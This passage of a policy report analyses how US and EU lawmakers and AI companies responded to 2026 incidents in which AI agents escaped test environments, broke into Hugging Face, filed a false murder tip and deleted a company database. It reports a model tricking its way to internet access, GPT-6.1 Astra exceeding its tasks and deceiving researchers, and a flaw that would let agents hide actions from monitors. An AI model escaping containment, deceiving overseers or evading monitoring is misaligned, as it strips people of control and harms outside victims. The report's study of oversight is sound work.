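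|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 10 days |
| False murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 81 days |
| Anthropic's earliest intrusion | April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| First visa applications | August 2025 | October 2026 | About 14 months |

OpenAI was quickest in the case where the victim noticed the attack and went public first. In the other three, Anthropic had to find the incident in its own records. Any count for the autumn of 2026 is therefore likely to grow, and a rising total could simply mean that companies are searching harder. No failure rate can be calculated from the databases, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

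### The companies' own pauses

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's first pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks, and only for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Because of that evidence, OpenAI might have slowed down even without the break-in. Axios reported at the time that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

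The second pause was broader but even shorter. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, while the Press Trust of India gives 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped using them internally with tools. It resumed on 1 October, after cutting off internet access for training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted about a week if it began around 25 September, when OpenAI made it public.

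OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October and was supposed to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model did not meet its standards for staying within authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have been released.

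Some restrictions have outlasted the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that frontier models now train without live internet access and must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI concedes that its requirements slow releases. Outsiders can't fully check how well these measures work. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

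#### Anthropic and the calls to slow down

The International Bar Association writes that Anthropic "paused training" in late July, which overstates the pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a halt to outside cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in some riskier training environments. By the end of August, the company described the evaluation pause in the past tense. In the meantime, it had built a monitor that blocks suspected escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October disclosures, it restricted some internet access during tests.

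On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development within the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match it. Evaluators may catch problems earlier, but they don't slow development by themselves. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

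In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an "emergency brake" so that an authorised person could always stop a model in the middle of a task, according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*. His proposal was closer to a limit on agents in use.

The announced pauses covered training, testing and internal use, but not products already on sale. Apart from making them wait for a better Astra, the pauses gave businesses little reason to change their plans for agents.

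### The incidents as a warning shot

OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence. The break-in fits the definition of a warning shot, since the harm was limited and the agents showed that they could do much worse. It fits less well with the conditions that seem to help bring about new rules.

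The cause is fairly clear by the standards of AI, and outsiders have examined the transcripts. But the explanation makes it easy to treat the break-in as one company's mistake. OpenAI can say that it left a gap in a test environment and has closed it, and Anthropic can say that it had a misunderstanding with a contractor. Both explanations are largely true, and neither is evidence that a shopping agent needs new limits.

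Workable solutions, namely better isolation and monitoring, were also ready. The companies adopted them voluntarily within weeks, which may have reduced the pressure to make them compulsory. The incidents also created demand for more AI. OpenAI now has teams of its own models attack its defences, and it argues that safeguards must work as fast as the agents do. A trusted investigator was only partly in place, because METR was there by invitation and had no power to demand access.

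The biggest weakness of these incidents as a trigger for limits on agents is that they changed hardly anyone's daily life. The break-in did not cut people off from their bank accounts or empty any shops. The PocketOS outage came closer to that kind of disruption, but it affected only one company and its customers.

However, public attention doesn't always depend on how much damage an incident does. A murder tip in a spam folder and 20 unusable visa forms did almost no harm, but anyone can understand them, and they involved the government's own systems. On the day Anthropic published its report on them, the White House told AI companies that disclosing such incidents was "not optional".

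## The response in the United States

By early December 2026, no federal law limited the autonomy of AI agents. Members of Congress had proposed many rules since the summer. The bills that responded most directly to the July break-in covered reporting, audits, shutdown powers, security standards and liability, but none would itself require a person to approve an agent's actions in advance. The White House preferred a voluntary accord with the largest AI companies, backed by the threat of lawsuits.

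Members of Congress already had drafts ready when the news broke. Senator Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, his competition-focused draft from June, on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. He cited the break-in at the time, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Two House bills followed on 23 July. The copy of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on its sponsor's website carries a stamp from 13 July, three days before the public heard of the break-in. This fits the pattern Kingdon described, in which people attach old proposals to a new problem, and it helps to explain why some of the proposals fit the problem badly.

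| Measure | Form of restriction | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Limit on access | Binding, but lifted on 30 June |
| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Vetting of agent vendors, duties to users | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Incident reports, shutdown orders | Bill, in committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Incident reports, audits, emergency orders | Bill, under revision |
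| Stop Rogue AI Act | Security standards for deployers | Bill; voluntary for most even if it passes |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability for hacking, court orders | Bill |
| CLAIM Act | Liability for developers | Draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban | Bill |
| White House accord | Internal and outside audits | Signed, voluntary |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | None so far | Investigation |

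### The export controls of June

The federal government had already forced two models off the market a month before the break-in. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't verify its customers' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

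As with ChatGPT in Italy, the company switched off its service in response to a narrower order. The export controls restricted who could use the models but did not limit what the models could do unsupervised. Still, they show how quickly officials can act when an existing law roughly fits. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act thought this use of export law was "awkward" and wanted a power designed for the purpose.

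### The AI Kill Switch Act

#### What the clauses say

The bill, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would apply to a company that operates an AI system, or a product built on one, and offers it to others. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would review these definitions every year, so coverage could change without another vote in Congress.

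A start-up that builds a shopping agent on a large developer's model would probably fall below the revenue threshold, but it would still lose its agent if the department ordered the developer to shut down the model. The bill wouldn't cover a bank that runs agents only for its own staff, because the bank doesn't offer the system to anyone else.

Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut down the whole system. The department would have 90 days to write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. For a business that depends on an agent, switching to an earlier version would be much less disruptive than losing the agent.

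The company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

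Only the second kind requires any damage. The bill's examples of the fourth kind are serious, such as a system that obtains its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission. But a literal reading might also include a shopping agent that starts collecting loyalty points instead of finding a cheap printer. The department would then either receive many trivial reports or have to set its own threshold.

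Once the department determines that an incident has occurred, it could order any proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The department would then have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

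The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so either penalty would exceed that revenue. A company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, would lose about 15% of its revenue by defying an order and might be tempted to pay the penalty for a few days while it appealed. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

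#### Why the bill may miss the Hugging Face break-in

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the break-in. But the bill covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test at the time. Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event probably wouldn't trigger the bill's powers.

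The second obstacle is that the bill applies to companies based on the technology they offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the test used a model OpenAI hadn't released. OpenAI's commercial products would presumably bring the company under the bill, but it could argue that the bill doesn't cover an unreleased model.

A government lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that an environment hundreds of agents have escaped from is not controlled. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would rely on that phrase.

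The exclusion also mentions testing but not training, and the agents' messages began in a training run. If the warning signs that OpenAI staff noticed in late May counted as a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the department by about mid-June, a month before the break-in. That early report might have been the bill's most useful effect, but requiring it depends on a generous reading of two definitions.

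A shutdown order would have come too late, because Hugging Face cut off the agents a week before OpenAI realised they were its own. A 15-day deadline would not have made OpenAI disclose the incident sooner, because the company went public the day after it realised this.

The exclusion presumably exists so that companies can look for dangerous behaviour without having to report every instance they find. Congress could keep that protection but limit it to tests that affect nobody outside the company. The bill would then be much more likely to cover the break-in, and possibly the false murder tip.

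### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) is more relevant to what happened in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities. Developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The largest would also need continuous assessment by a government-licensed organisation.

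The bill would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, a fifth of the time the AI Kill Switch Act allows. Such incidents include loss of control of a model, and the only exception for tests is for a model that deceives its developer in an evaluation designed to provoke deception. The developer would therefore probably have had to report the break-in, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

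The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, this order could come before anything has gone wrong. But the risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The agents at Hugging Face did nothing on that scale, so the Secretary would have had to argue that they might do so next.

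A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at the latest, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. An order could be limited to certain users or purposes. By default, it would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, so a developer couldn't escape it just by retraining the model and selling it under a new name.

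The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give developers some protection against improvised measures like the June export controls. But this exclusivity clause could conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act. Homeland Security might argue that its orders fall outside the clause because they respond to incidents that have already happened, and a developer facing penalties of $20 million a day would challenge that argument in court. If Congress wants both bills, it will have to decide which department is in charge.

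### Standards for companies that use agents

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, focuses on organisations that deploy AI agents. According to Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for using agents securely. Organisations would keep a continuous inventory of their agents, verify what the agents do, and record those actions in logs that reveal any tampering.

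Most businesses could ignore the standards. Federal civilian agencies would have to apply them, and the bill would push contractors bidding for new government work to meet them. Since many large companies sell to the government, the standards might spread well beyond their legal reach. They might also speed up the adoption of agents, because a security department is more likely to allow agents it can see. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software and has a commercial interest in the bill.

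An inventory would not have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, because the company already knew about the agent. The log would have shown afterwards what went wrong. A standard could go further and recommend human approval for irreversible actions, but Congress would be leaving technical staff to decide whether to include that recommendation.

### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration argues that existing liability law works better than new regulation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. This approach is attractive because nobody in government has to predict which actions are dangerous, and a developer that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to limit the agent's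 autonomy where mistakes are expensive.

Liability law works only if courts can hold someone responsible. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether the developer or the deployer is responsible. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and "no one could be liable under current law".

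Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, was more optimistic at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his view that state law on negligence and defective products is flexible enough to apply to agents. But he recognised the problem of intent in criminal cases and urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were careful.

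#### Two bills on liability

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the day after the hearing. It would make liability depend largely on carelessness rather than intent. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the hacking law would apply to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

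OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing about its models' abilities, since it was measuring them at the time. A court would have had to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop a developer or operator from hacking, which could have the same effect as a court-ordered shutdown. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help someone whose agent uses its own login to order fifty printers.

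Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is broader. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would have to pay for harm even if they took reasonable care.

Suppose that one in every 10,000 unsupervised purchases by an agent crashes a small shop's website and costs the shop $500, an average of 5 cents per purchase, and that a confirmation screen would prevent the crashes but take up 10 cents' worth of the user's time per purchase. Under a carelessness standard, a court could find it reasonable to leave out the screen, and the shop would bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer would pay the shop but would still leave out the screen, because 5 cents is less than 10. The agent would become slightly more expensive but keep the same autonomy. If each crash cost $5,000, the average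 harm would be 50 cents per purchase, and either standard would give the developer reason to add the screen. Liability therefore tends to limit autonomy only in high-stakes uses, provided that courts and companies can estimate the harm and the burden of preventing it.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes new terms from a major AI provider that make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can shift the cost from the provider to the customer, but it doesn't normally stop an outsider like the shop from suing either one. A cautious company might well postpone using an agent because of the contract alone, before Congress passes any law.

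### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that calls for "layers of controls and audits", including outside auditors. Trump described the commitment as "morally binding". In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal responds that companies could stop being morally bound.

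The accord may still help if the auditors are independent and the companies let them publish. But it doesn't give any authority the power to stop an agent, and a company could withdraw without breaking the law. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also need an exemption from competition law. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley rejects such an exemption.

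The tone hardened after Anthropic disclosed the false murder tip. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays. Yet two months later, mandatory incident reporting was still among the leading proposals in Congress, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The demand therefore seems to rest on political pressure rather than a general legal duty. Companies still have some reason to comply, because the government controls exports and awards large contracts.

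The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has firmer powers. On 30 September, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but the inquiry has not yet led to any restrictions. Ohm told the Senate that the agency's authority over unfair and deceptive practices could apply to agents. For example, the agency could act without waiting for Congress if a company had promised customers safeguards that it didn't have. Its cases often end in an order that binds one company for up to 20 years, so the inquiry could lead to restrictions on individual companies that last long after public attention fades.

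### The states

California and New York already have laws on frontier models, though neither limits how much an agent may do alone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and generally gives developers 15 days to report critical incidents to the state. As the legislature passed it in 2025, the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify unless the models had deceived their developer in a dangerous way. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two as a closely related frontier safety law.

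The FRONTIER Act targets all three. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Its supporters want to avoid a different set of rules in every state, as Representative Scott Peters argues in the press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.

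Trahan has since moved towards his position. According to a summary she released on 19 November, federal law would override only weaker state laws. A federal deadline of 72 hours would override California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the change, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

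This dispute matters less for everyday agents than for the companies that train models. Even the original bill would let states regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, so a state could still require a shopping agent to ask before it pays.

State attorneys general can already enforce general consumer-protection laws, which the FRONTIER Act would preserve, and a settlement with one of them could limit a company's agents before Congress does. The bill would also let them receive incident reports and sue developers that break the reporting rules. In November, Democrats won the attorney general's office in Texas and four other states, along with six governorships. Lau and colleagues expect states to move faster than Congress, but the campaign promises their paper mentions were about data centres and surveillance, so states may not make agents their first priority.

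### The new Congress and the veto

Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before then. If he doesn't get one, he will be better placed to get one in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership.

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. These majorities let them hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the President's signature. Under current Senate rules, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would then need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

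The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act both have Republican sponsors, but more Republican votes would be hard to find at the moment. At Hawley's hearing, most of his Republican colleagues stressed competition with China. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters, including a majority of Republicans, supported requiring a shutdown capability, but no actual shutdown has tested that support. A worse incident could change the deciding votes in the Senate, especially if it harmed those senators' constituents.

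A veto could block any of the federal bills, or an approval rule if someone proposed one. The president would almost certainly veto the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. A veto couldn't undo state laws or stop private lawsuits.

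Democrats also disagree among themselves. AP found no consensus in early December on which ideas should go into a final bill, or on whether it should override state law. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from them. One analyst suggested building on the legislative framework the White House published in March, which might help avoid a veto. But that framework covered children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, which have little to do with limits on agents.

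Liability may offer a better chance of agreement. An administration that wants lawsuits to hold AI companies accountable would find it somewhat hard to justify vetoing a bill that makes those lawsuits possible. Supporters could also attach a narrow measure, such as incident reporting, to a law the President wants to sign. Members of both parties are already trying to add restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

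## The response in the European Union

The European Union had already adopted the AI Act, in 2024, when the summer's incidents happened. On 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. By early December the Commission had asked many questions but hadn't restricted any agent. The Act's main rules on human oversight don't apply yet, and lawyers disagree about whether the rest covers a model that escapes during a test.

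### Duties on models and duties on uses

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable models, generally those above the Act's computing threshold, must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These include cybersecurity risks and the risk of AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The same developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces these rules. The rules do not limit how long an agent may work alone. The developer chooses the safeguards, and the AI Office judges whether they are good enough.

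The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, which the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. These duties would cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that buys a printer. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively and interrupt it. An organisation that uses the system must assign someone competent to oversee it. These requirements come closer to a limit on autonomy, although nobody has to approve each action.

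| | Most capable general-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Human oversight, among others |
| Who must comply | Developers | Developers and deployers |
| Who enforces | The Commission, through the AI Office | Mainly national authorities |
| Strongest measure | Withdrawal or recall from the EU market | Withdrawal or recall from the market |
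| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Generally the same |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
| Fines possible from | 2 August 2026 | When the duties start |

The fines of up to 7% of yearly revenue that The Indian Express mentions are for practices the EU AI Act bans outright. A 3% fine for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest daily penalty in the American AI Kill Switch Act.

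National authorities can act against AI systems that break the rules. They can have a high-risk system restricted or recalled even for missing paperwork if the provider doesn't fix it, as the European Commission's *Article 83* explains. If the Commission finds one country's measure against a system justified, all member states must restrict that system under Article 81, which Springlex (2024) reproduces. However, providers have no oversight duty until December 2027.

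### The postponed oversight rules

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the Commission's new powers. An amending law delayed them by 16 months for stand-alone systems and, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies, until 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments, which had made compliance harder than expected.

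The delay wasn't a response to the break-in, since the regulation is dated 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. The EU published it on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement, and it took effect the following Monday. Parliament and Council had voted on it in June, so stopping it would have meant reopening a finished law. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window opened just after the legislators had dealt with the subject.

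An agent launched before the new date may also escape the rules for longer. Under European Commission guidance, which still uses the original date, the high-risk rules cover an older system only if it changes significantly. Older systems used by public authorities have until the end of 2030 to comply. Agents change often, so many would probably lose this exemption, but a company that wants to avoid the oversight rules has some reason to launch early and limit later changes.

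The same amending law that gave deployers more time to comply also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

### How the Commission can restrict a model

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". This is formally a request, but it is close to a shutdown order because a provider that ignores it risks a fine.

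The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, for example by cutting its agents off from the internet, only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU. The article sets no such condition for a recall, even though a recall is the harsher measure. A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for a recall.

An agreement with the provider may be the fastest way for the EU to limit agents. Before it requests anything, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. OpenAI's ban on live internet access during frontier training is company policy, which it could change. If OpenAI offered the same restriction to the Commission, it could become a legal limit on agents without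 the two sides having to settle what the Act covers. Italy lifted its block on ChatGPT on similar terms.

Most large developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Their commitments include reassessing risks after a serious incident. Meta hasn't signed, so it must show that it complies with the Act in another way.

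The AI Office may not be able to use its powers quickly. In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered access to one of its hacking models, while four or five meetings about Anthropic's Mythos had produced nothing definite. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access where necessary. But the US government had tightly restricted Mythos abroad, and the EU's cybersecurity agency could test it only after months of negotiation. A European official told the news agency AFP that this could happen again, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). Staffing is another constraint. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff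 worked on AI safety.

### From questions to possible proceedings

The Commission's first contacts about the incidents were informal. At the end of July, its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them before going public. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that by 21 September the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. The office asked the companies how they secured their models, whether outsiders could test them, and how they monitored the models after release.

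On 9 October the Act's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. Five days later, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

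Accounts differ on how specific the October requests were. Bloomberg describes them as questions about the break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests were general and that questions about the incidents themselves followed on 6 November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she explains that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She also conceded that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

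EU law requires companies to report serious incidents. Virkkunen said the companies had done so, but by September the Commission had acknowledged that at least one report was missing. In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. Soares writes that OpenAI never filed the required report.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. The proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission hasn't confirmed the plan. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

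By then, 146 days had passed since the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. That is longer than the wait for a first restriction in any of the earlier accidents, even counting the 737 MAX from its first crash. Formal proceedings wouldn't be a restriction either, and they could end with a fine, promises or nothing.

Political pressure may also push the Commission to accept promises. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. The EU depends heavily on American technology, so taking a leading model off the market would hurt European businesses too.

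### The dispute over testing

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test and involved at least one unreleased model. The most relevant clause of the EU AI Act, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development "prior to" a model's release (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Article 3(63) supports this reading, because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release.

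Four members of the European Parliament accept that the Act doesn't cover testing, and they want to change it. One of them, Brando Benifei, helped negotiate the Act. They say the gap leaves people and businesses in Europe unprotected from dangerous experiments.

The Commission disagrees, but it has given three different explanations of its position. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Act can apply from the test phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. An unnamed official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission gave Soares the broadest version, in which the duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

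#### Escape and the market

The official's version is the easiest to understand, but it has the least support in the text. For models, Article 2 covers companies that place them on the EU market, which means supplying them there commercially for the first time. OpenAI didn't supply Hugging Face with anything, and Article 2 doesn't treat damage to the European market as equivalent to selling in it.

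It is also uncertain whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. The official cited Hugging Face as a case that affected the EU market, but Bloomberg reports that the Commission was still asking the companies about this.

Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that this applies to tests in which agents reach the internet, but Article 3 defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. OpenAI was trying to keep its test sealed, and Anthropic thought it was running a simulation, so their tests may not fit that definition. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only remove the exclusion, and the Commission would still need to show that the Act covered the model.

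Another clause in Article 2 covers foreign companies if somebody uses the output of their AI systems in the EU. That clause doesn't fit a break-in very well either, because the victim of an attack isn't using the attacker's output in any normal sense. It also concerns AI systems, whereas the duties on loss of control apply to models.

#### The Commission's better argument

The version based on a model's whole life has more support. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks from developing a model, as well as from selling and using it. This is compatible with Article 3(63) if the Act covers development only for models that are already on the market or later reach it.

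If OpenAI's unreleased model came from the same main training run as one it already sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that they were two versions of one model. It could also focus instead on whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risks of its existing products. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar approach, saying the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

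The exclusion for activity before release doesn't cover some incidents. Anthropic had been selling Claude Haiku 4.5 for nine months when the model submitted the false murder tip in Philadelphia, so the exclusion wouldn't help the company. In that case the Commission's difficulty would be that the incident had no obvious effect in Europe.

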